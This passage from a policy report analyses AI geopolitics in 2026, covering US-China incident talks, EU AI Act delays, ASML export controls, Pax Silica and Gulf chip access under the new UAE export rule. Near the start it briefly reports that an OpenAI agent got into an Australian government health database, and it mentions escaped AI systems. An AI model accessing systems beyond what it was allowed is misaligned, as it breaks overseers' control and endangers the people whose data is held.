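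The two positions are compatible, but China's actions make the first less convincing. It has asked the UN for a broad framework, yet its specific arrangement on incidents is with the United States alone. Critics can reasonably see this as the start of a two-power system, in which Washington and Beijing decide what counts as a danger and other countries find out afterward.

Other countries have a direct interest in those decisions. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. At the Security Council that day, Pakistan's foreign minister said that measures taken in the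 name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". He spoke before the summit agreement, but his concern applies to any safety rules that the two largest AI powers write alone.

Supporters of bilateral talks reply that most of the world's advanced AI comes from the United States and China, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger. Two governments can also settle the details of an alert system faster than 193 can. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports their case. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and later submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most other states joined. But the treaty let the two powers keep their weapons, which many governments still resent.

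So far the bilateral talks have done little to reduce the UN's role. The Global Dialogue had no alert system for Washington and Beijing to bypass, and a channel that prevents a misunderstanding between them would benefit other countries too. The risk to universal forums would grow if the two governments privately agreed on testing standards or access limits and then presented them to other countries as settled. They could avoid much of this risk by bringing their definition of an incident to the Global Dialogue's New York session in May 2027 and by promising to warn any country that an escaped AI system reaches.

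## Europe as rule-maker, chip buyer and supplier of chip machinery

European governments have more to offer in AI talks than most other countries that Washington and Beijing could exclude. The European Union has written the most extensive AI law in force and would like other governments to follow its example. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. But Europe depends on American chips, cloud services and AI models, which makes American demands about the law or the machines harder to resist.

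The EU institutions write AI law, while national governments decide on export licences. At the UN, an EU representative may speak, but only the 27 member states can vote.

### The AI Act at the UN

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. Foreign companies that sell in the EU must comply too. Some find it easier to follow European rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product, and some governments copy the rules. This is known as the "Brussels effect". *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, counts the effect among Europe's core strengths in digital policy.

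EU representatives present the Act at the UN as proof that regulation is possible. António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, described it to the Security Council in September 2025. He said, "We call for the same ambition at international level", according to the UN transcript in *Open debate of the Security Council*. He asked for global standards, transparency and ways to hold developers and users of AI to account.

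Roberto Viola of the European Commission, who delivered the EU's statement at the Global Dialogue in July 2026, argued that a credible scientific baseline would help avoid "a race to the bottom", in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost. Governments that share evidence would find it harder to dismiss a risk their competitors take seriously. They could still decide to run the risk, so evidence alone would not stop such a race. The EU also has a commercial interest in preventing one, because European companies would suffer if their foreign competitors had no rules to follow.

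The EU tried to reassure governments that worry about the cost of regulation. The European External Action Service writes that the EU's law "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable".

### The delay to the high-risk rules

On 29 June 2026, a week before the Geneva meeting, EU member states gave final approval to postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify EU digital law. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the postponement took effect on 27 July. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

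Other parts of the Act went ahead or became stricter. Some transparency rules took effect in August, and from December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Omnibus also kept the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Those duties matter more than the high-risk rules to the UN debate about the most powerful AI systems.

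The official reason for the delay was that companies needed more time, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that political pressure also contributed, since large technology companies had objected to the rules and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had linked tariff relief to changes in EU digital law. It adds that this pressure had support within member states and the Commission itself, so Washington was not forcing a change on a united Europe.

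Funcas warned in January that announcing a far-reaching law and then delaying it would damage the EU's credibility, and that other countries might go their own way. The American reaction to the EU's concession supports the first part of that warning. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Lutnick told European officials that the Omnibus did not go far enough, and that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on further digital reforms. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026) described the new regulation as one "whose only real purpose was to postpone a different European law".

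It is less clear that the delay made countries elsewhere less likely to follow the EU's rules. Kamath and Teevan note in *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’* that India, Brazil and Japan were developing their own digital rules well before the Omnibus. They recommend that the EU write standards with such countries instead of expecting them to adopt its own. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the hope that the Act will become the global standard with the view that it is one of several approaches that regulators can learn from. On the second view, a delay matters mainly because other governments must wait longer to learn whether the high-risk rules protect people and what they cost. They still won't know when the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

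### What ASML's machines do

A lithography machine prints the pattern of a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer. It shines light through or off a patterned plate, and lenses or mirrors project a smaller image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chipmakers then use chemicals to turn the exposed pattern into part of a circuit, and repeat the process for dozens of layers.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, so more transistors fit on each chip. ASML sells two main kinds of machine:

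- Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in their most advanced versions. These are called immersion machines because they put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.
- Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes them.

A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine. This takes longer and causes more defects, but it is how SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips. That is why the US government wants to restrict these older immersion machines as well.

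### How Dutch rules came to follow American requests

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, credits the first Trump administration with persuading the Dutch to block those sales.

The Biden administration then asked for limits on DUV machines. A Dutch minister replied that the Netherlands would not summarily accept new American restrictions, as Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* reported. In June 2023 the Dutch government nevertheless decided to require licences for the most advanced immersion machines. *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, from the Italian university institute IEP Bocconi, says that US officials had brought their support for Ukraine into the negotiations.

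Later that year Washington imposed its own licence requirement on two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which it could do because ASML uses American suppliers. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced a matching requirement, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to ship those models (ASML's *Announcement* (2024)). The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted "for our safety". The change made little difference to Chinese customers, but it returned the decision on each sale to the Dutch government.

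The Dutch have kept more freedom over servicing. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* notes that Mark Rutte's government departed from American policy mainly by letting ASML continue some of this work in China. US officials pressed the Dutch on servicing in 2024. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that allies must not undermine American controls by "backfilling", or selling China what American companies may not, and threatened unilateral action.

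### China's response

In 2024, China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" with the Dutch decision but directed most of its criticism at Washington, which it accused of coercing other countries, according to the South China Morning Post. This let Beijing object without treating the Netherlands as an enemy, which made sense while Chinese factories still needed ASML. For their part, the Netherlands and Japan often acted discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

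China can also put pressure on Europe. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association, reported that China had tightened controls on exports of gallium and germanium, affecting European supplies. The move may have been unrelated to ASML, since China has several disputes over minerals. A more direct risk to the company is China's blocking rules, which let Beijing penalise firms for obeying foreign restrictions it considers illegitimate. If ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines because of an American law, it could face claims in China.

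### Who in the EU decides

EU law sets a common list of dual-use goods and common procedures, but national authorities issue the licences. A member state may also control extra items for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with the DUV machines. The United States therefore needed to persuade only the Dutch government.

The Dutch got little help from the rest of the EU in 2023. IEP Bocconi argues that Europe should have used ASML to obtain chip technology it lacks. It also says the largest member states worried more about how American subsidies would affect their carmakers and saw ASML as something to trade for relief. A joint EU decision would have made the Dutch harder to pressure, but it could also have let other countries sacrifice Dutch exports to help their own industries. The Dutch government therefore has reason to want European support while keeping the final decision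 for itself.

### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would leave the Dutch much less choice. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (Van Gerven, 2026) reported that the bill would ban all exports to China of immersion machines, which the Dutch restrict only in part.

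China provided about a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, so the company has a lot to lose from US curbs on its exports. But the Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly on principle. A spokesperson said in November that each country should set its own export rules and that measures reaching across borders are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch government would rather judge sales case by case and coordinate voluntarily with other suppliers.

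The bill's supporters answer that voluntary coordination has left gaps, so American toolmakers lose sales in China while foreign competitors keep supplying machines to Chinese factories. The case for acting quickly is stronger because Chinese companies are stockpiling. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that two Chinese memory-chip makers have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

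A ban on servicing would therefore have a quicker effect than a ban on sales. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. It also quotes an estimate that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster, though Epoch AI's researchers do not expect replacements for the most advanced machines until after 2030.

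Critics of the bill also complain that Washington lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China while asking the Dutch to give up machine sales. Security is a reason to treat the two differently, since a chip adds to China's computing power once, while a lithography machine can help make chips for many years. That explains Washington's focus on ASML, but not why a Dutch company should bear the cost without compensation. The softened version of the bill in the House's defence package leaves the basic disagreement in place because it still uses American law to restrict foreign tools.

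### Dependence on American chips and models

Europe supplies machines for making chips but designs and manufactures hardly any leading AI chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted ten EU members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, from caps on chip purchases but left the other 17 facing limits. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and that it was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

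The tiers also divided the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. A company could have built a large data centre in Germany but might have needed special approval to build the same one in Poland. American officials could reply that each EU country enforces export controls itself, and that smugglers look for the country with the weakest checks.

The Trump administration dropped the rule, but the EU still wanted assurance that it could buy advanced chips. Under a joint statement of August 2025, the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The Commission understood the statement to guarantee access to advanced chips and planned to ask Washington to confirm that this access would be "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Because the statement is political, it gives European buyers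 some protection, but less than a law would.

The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 extended the worry from chips to AI models. At the G7 summit five days later, President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday (2026)). He warned that American AI companies would be worth less if they could switch off access at any time. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

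### The plans discussed in Dublin

The Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the Anthropic order. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing AI models, and expected to raise about €30 billion for them. She estimated Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider aims, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that the money would pay for computing power and leading European models, among other things, and would come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget.

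Most of this money is not yet available. An earlier programme promised €20 billion for gigafactories, but it stalled as member states argued over the budget for 2028 to 2034 (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). Even the full €500 billion (about $550 billion) is less than the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

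The gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American chips. European developers could train models in Europe without renting from an American cloud company, and a government could give them priority. But the data centres would probably run mostly on American chips. The EU has agreed to buy $40 billion of chips, which is more than the whole gigafactory budget of about $33 billion. The US government could still refuse to sell the next generation, though it could not easily take away chips already installed in Europe.

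Member states also disagree about how far to move away from American suppliers. Macron wants European AI companies to find their computing power, capital and customers in Europe. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, defended those firms at the end of November, when the Commission received a new blueprint for catching up in AI (NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026)).

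### Why Europeans joined Pax Silica

The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, on 23 June 2026. The European Commission's public reasons were secure supplies and opportunities for European business. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes international cooperation as part of building European sovereignty.

Another reason for the EU to join Pax Silica was to keep its members united. Several member governments had already moved ahead on their own, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, and Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a common position towards Washington. If the EU had stayed out, the United States could have dealt with member states one at a time, as it had with the Dutch over ASML.

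France was the most outspoken sceptic of the US-led Pax Silica initiative. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* reports that France saw it as an attempt to "colonize" Europe and undermine its technological independence. France and others asked for guarantees, and the Commission got the United States to confirm that the declaration was not legally binding. The Commission also told member states that joining would not affect their export controls or the EU's freedom to regulate. Their ambassadors then approved it on 3 June without discussion.

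Those terms help explain how Europeans can join an American coalition and still support the UN process that Washington rejects. The declaration does not require members to oppose UN talks on AI. Estonia, whose ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue, became an observer in Pax Silica less than two weeks before the Geneva session.

Joining also let the Netherlands keep a channel open to the US government, whose policy it wanted to change. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington that same week to lobby against the MATCH Act. Membership did not settle the dispute, which was just as sharp in November.

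### France and the United Kingdom

France and Britain, unlike the EU, can veto Security Council decisions. France called the September 2026 briefing on the most advanced AI systems, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He also called for a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua. That proposal is more specific than the EU's request in Geneva for shared evidence and cooperation.

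France's positions on AI rules and AI access are in tension. Barrot wants rules within the UN, where China has a veto in the Security Council, while Macron said at the G7 that democracies want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. The two aims are compatible if the UN rules cover safety and leave access to national governments. But China asks for safety rules and access in the same speeches, so France would probably have to discuss access to get Chinese agreement on safety.

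Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act binds British companies only when they do business in the EU. Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and is closer to Washington than France is on supply chains, but its ministers have sounded more European on regulation. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council in September 2026 that governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and that AI's great benefits would come only with regulation. A year earlier David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, had told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations.

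Britain could sign Pax Silica six months before the EU because it did not need 27 governments to agree on a position. But its market is much smaller than the EU's, so foreign AI companies have less reason to adopt British rules worldwide.

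## How Gulf states obtain chips and keep ties with both sides

The Gulf monarchies make neither advanced chips nor the machines needed to make them, and their home markets are small. But they want to sell computing power to other countries, and they can offer Washington energy, money and military cooperation in return for chips. Two companies lead the effort. G42 is a state-backed group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, which launched in May 2025, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

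### What the Gulf offers and what it wants

*From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) describes the region's advantages. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) hold about a third of the world's crude oil reserves and a fifth of its natural gas. They also have four of the ten largest sovereign wealth funds, and undersea cables connect them to customers in Asia, Africa and Europe.

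In 2023 the six Gulf states generated about 756 terawatt-hours of electricity, an average of 86 gigawatts. Abu Dhabi is planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which would use about 6 per cent of that electricity if it ran at full power all year. That is a heavy load for one site, but their governments can afford to build the power stations themselves.

Soliman thinks the region could install 5 to 10 per cent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an American venture capital firm, supported his study, which argues for a closer partnership between the United States and the Gulf. The forecast is probably optimistic.

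In return, Gulf governments want a dependable supply of chips, which they need to build a source of income that will outlast oil. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) mentions speculation that they chose American technology partly to keep the United States committed to their defence. They are also short of engineers. By one estimate, only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's.

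### From the 2023 licence requirement to the first chips

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to most countries in group D:4 because it feared that chips would reach China through them. The group included the UAE at the time and still includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman.

In the UAE, the worry centred on G42, which used Huawei equipment. G42 removed it, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

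That autumn BIS offered data centres a faster route to chips. An operator that passed a review of its security and customers could become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The 2026 rule for the UAE also approved the buyer instead of each shipment.

The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era caps on chip purchases just before the president visited the Gulf in May 2025. During the visit, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with Nvidia and other American companies. The partnership would allow up to 500,000 chips a year, according to TNW. The UAE promised to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States.

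The agreements did not replace export licences, which came slowly. US officials pressed the UAE to keep its investment promises, and some still worried about its relationship with China. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

The authorised chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), so the authorisation covered about 6 per cent of its plan. By early July 2026, only a first batch had reached G42.

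In February 2026 Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a system that would show American officials whether anyone was using its chip clusters in breach of US export rules. Middle East AI News describes a design that uses cryptography to track the chips' location and use continuously, rather than periodically as in an ordinary audit.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

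The UAE got much easier access on 10 July 2026, when BIS changed its status under the EAR. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule, which made three main changes:

- It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for missile technology. This opened up several exceptions to the usual licensing rules. For example, a company can now send certain military-grade drones to an Emirati trade show without a licence.
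- It added the UAE to group A:5, alongside many of America's closest allies. Countries in this group can use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to receive many sensitive goods without individual licences, but in the UAE only approved buyers can use it.
- It kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted the buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

Without the third change, the other two would have opened the whole country to chip sales, because BIS was not enforcing its general licence requirement in A:5 countries. The list divides buyers as follows:

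| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| Any other company, including state-owned ones | No | No |

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving the company.

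Suppose that in September 2026 an American manufacturer had an order for GB300 servers from Core42, an Emirati company that planned to run them in its own data centre. The chips were on the control list and the UAE still had a licence requirement, so the manufacturer had to check who would receive and use them. Core42 was on the list of exempt companies and was the only recipient and user, so the sale needed no licence. A reseller or shipping company handling the order did not have to be on that list. But if Core42 had been buying the servers for a private bank to operate, the bank would have been an end user, and the exemption would not have applied.

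The manufacturer also had to watch for signs that someone would divert the chips or use them in a forbidden way. Under the rule, being on the list does not override the EAR's other restrictions on users and uses.

The second buyer was an oil company owned by the Emirati government. The government could buy chips freely, but the exemption covers government agencies and not the corporations they own, so the manufacturer needed a licence. The oil company could instead ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS would then have five days to inform the company. The list had not grown by late August, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026).

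The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, while Just Security says it gives the government and G42 "near-unfettered access". Both are right, because the list is short but includes the companies most likely to build very large data centres.

G42's exemption is also temporary. The rule gives G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", after which they would have to apply like anyone else. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, though G42 would not comment. TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it would not need renewing. It would be more secure than an exemption with an end date, but the US government could still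 change the rule.

### The reasons for the rule and the fear of leakage

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the change mainly as recognition of an ally. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, held since September 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the US and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The rule itself adds that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States and has an effective export-control system.

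Earlier administrations refused such a change because they feared that chips would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Smugglers could take servers out of the UAE, or Chinese companies could rent them remotely. Just Security stresses the second danger. The limits on remote use by Chinese companies were conditions of G42's licences, so they ended once G42 no longer needed a licence.

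Emirati officials reject this criticism. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate". G42's tracking system supports his case, because it should quickly detect an attempt to move the chips or rent them to a Chinese company. But the July rule does not make the system a condition of approval. A company that hopes for American owners has a strong reason to keep its promise, though Washington gave up a simple way to enforce it.

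BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access closed part of the gap, because it applies worldwide and appears to cover G42. The operator of a cluster of any size could still rent Chinese companies computing power below the rule's threshold without needing a licence.

Critics also question the administration's motives. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report, counts at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. Helberg rejected the suggestion of a quid pro quo, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. There has been no finding of improper conduct. The timing justifies an investigation, but it does not show that the UAE got the chips in return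 for the investment.

Another complaint is that Washington asked for too little. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in July and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The administration could answer that it had already received military help, investment and G42's break with Huawei. It also kept some leverage over G42 by setting the April 2027 deadline.

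### What the war did to the data centres

The war that helped the UAE get access to chips also made them harder to use. Early in the fighting, Iran aimed drones and missiles at data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when missiles hit its Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also published a video threatening Stargate UAE, although satellite images suggest work there has continued.

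Before the war, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, slightly faster than the two years typical in the United States. A Just Security analysis found that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the fighting delayed it by six months, raised construction costs other than computer equipment by 10 per cent, and added war insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year.

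The model describes a private investor who can choose between the two countries. The Emirati government might accept a lower return to have the industry at home. American technology companies, which make up most of the approved list, have less reason to do so. So far, American data centres have given Iran more targets in the Gulf rather than deterring attacks.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman

No other country in the Middle East has the UAE's new status, not even Israel. The four Gulf states most involved in the contest over AI compare as follows:

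| Country | Buying advanced AI chips | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence for approved buyers | Joined Pax Silica in January 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence needed; Humain received one in November 2025 | No reported membership of Pax Silica or WAICO |
| Qatar | Licence needed | Joined Pax Silica in January 2026 |
| Oman | Licence needed | Founding member of WAICO, July 2026 |

Saudi Arabia's plans resemble the UAE's, but it has less access to chips. Humain received some Nvidia Blackwell chips in December 2025, and by the end of August 2026 it was also running AMD chips for customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced plans to install about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, using up to 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW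 AI computing plan* (2026)). Most of this expansion will therefore serve an American company, which may make it easier for Washington to approve.

An analyst told Fortune (2026) in September that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. Two months later Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, closed a $2.6 billion deal for 49 per cent of Humain, which gives Humain money but adds no American ownership (Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026)).

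Saudi Arabia had not joined Pax Silica by January 2026, when Helberg said he had held first talks with Riyadh and noted that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial bilateral AI deal (Gulf News' *Major move*). It was not among the ten members that joined around the June summit. It has worked with Washington in other fields, and the two signed a civilian nuclear agreement on 22 July. Saudi Arabia had pursued that agreement for years instead of turning to Moscow or Beijing, according to Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia still views the US as its main strategic partner* (2026).

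Qatar joined Pax Silica shortly before the UAE. Its government expected better international partnerships in chips, computing and cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Qatar joins US-led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026). Membership did not bring Qatar an exemption like the UAE's. Bahrain signed the AI Opportunity statement at the June summit without being a member of the coalition.

Oman gave similar reasons for joining the Chinese-led organisation. Its Foreign Ministry said in *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) that membership would give the country access to new research and technology, the expertise of other members, and an active role in shaping AI governance. Oman has no company on the scale of G42 or Humain waiting for American chips, so it had less to lose by signing.

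### What Gulf governments say in international forums

At the UN, the six Gulf governments sound more like the Group of 77, to which they all belong, than like Washington. In July 2025 the head of the UAE's telecoms regulator, Majed Al Mesmar, and France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, co-chaired the ITU's one-day AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva, which was separate from the UN Global Dialogue that first met a year later. Their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025) says all countries need "a seat at the table" and lists access to computing infrastructure among the things that help AI serve the public interest, but it does not mention export controls.

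The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, went further at the Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026. He said that AI must be accessible to "the many" to keep it from becoming tyrannical, and he asked for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape AI's future, The National (2026) reported. Washington rejects almost exactly this kind of global authority, but the speech did not stop BIS from easing chip controls on the UAE four days later.

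Saudi Arabia has been more cautious about who should hold authority. Its ambassador, Abdulaziz Alwasil, spoke for the Arab countries at a General Assembly meeting in June 2026 and welcomed the Scientific Panel, according to VOI's *At the UN, Saudi Arabia Urges Global Governance of AI Use*. But he wanted member states to play the central role in any future arrangements and stressed each country's sovereign rights, Riyadh Daily reported. In Geneva the following month, the Saudi delegation presented the kingdom as a trusted partner in giving other countries fair access to AI (Okaz).

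The Gulf states' votes are consistent with these speeches. In February 2026, four countries voted against the Scientific Panel or abstained. None was a Gulf state, so each of the six either voted for the panel or did not vote. The Assembly adopted its main AI resolutions without a vote, so they don't show individual Gulf states' positions.

Saudi Arabia also works through smaller bodies, such as the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental group headquartered in Riyadh. At a Saudi summit in 2022, its members adopted a declaration on using AI to benefit people and nations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* lists eleven members, including Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Nigeria and Cyprus, but not the UAE. The group gives Saudi Arabia a leading position it could not have in a coalition run by Washington or Beijing. Saudi Arabia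 was also the first Arab country in the Global Partnership on AI, according to InDiplomacy.

### Whether the Gulf states still balance between the powers

The case that chips have tied the Gulf to Washington is strongest for the UAE. To get the chips, the Emirati AI company G42 gave up Chinese equipment, accepted audits by an American company and agreed to let US officials monitor its data centres. It may now sell a controlling stake to American investors. Going back to Chinese suppliers would put both its access to chips and that possible sale at risk.

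China could not easily replace American chips in the Gulf. Soliman wrote in December 2025 that China could not yet produce or deploy advanced chips for data centres on the scale the Gulf was planning, and Huawei's limited output in 2026 supports this. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify its partners, but the Washington Institute notes that most of Humain's partners are American, so the leverage Saudi Arabia hopes to gain still depends on the United States.

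Those who think the Gulf states are balancing between the United States and China can point out that the UAE kept its wider relationship with Beijing despite the break with Huawei, and that it publicly supports the UN. Gulf investors are also putting money into technology outside both countries. MGX is backing a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum-computing firm.

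The United States and the UAE also depend on each other. The UAE says it is ahead of schedule on a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American companies want its energy and capital. Just Security warns that the July rule will increase Emirati influence over American AI policy. That influence would grow if American companies came to rely on data centres in Abu Dhabi, though the war has made them more hesitant to build there.

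The two views mostly concern different subjects, advanced chips and diplomacy. The UAE has chosen the American side on chips, and switching would be very expensive. It has much more freedom in diplomacy, partly because Washington has not made chip sales depend on UN votes or speeches. Saudi Arabia has made fewer commitments to either side and has less access to chips. Oman, the only one of the four known to have joined the Chinese-led WAICO, had the least American hardware at stake. It would be a stronger sign of balancing if the UAE or Saudi Arabia signed the WAICO agreement while waiting for a large American chip order.

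## Complaints that a few countries and companies control AI

Most countries have far less to trade for chips than the Gulf states do, and many of their governments complain that a few countries and companies control AI. This general complaint combines three separate ones: that a few countries hold most of the compute, that a few governments write the rules, and that companies have too much say.

### Where the computing power is

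The most quoted figures come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report puts the United States' share of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent, and all other countries' combined share at 10 per cent.

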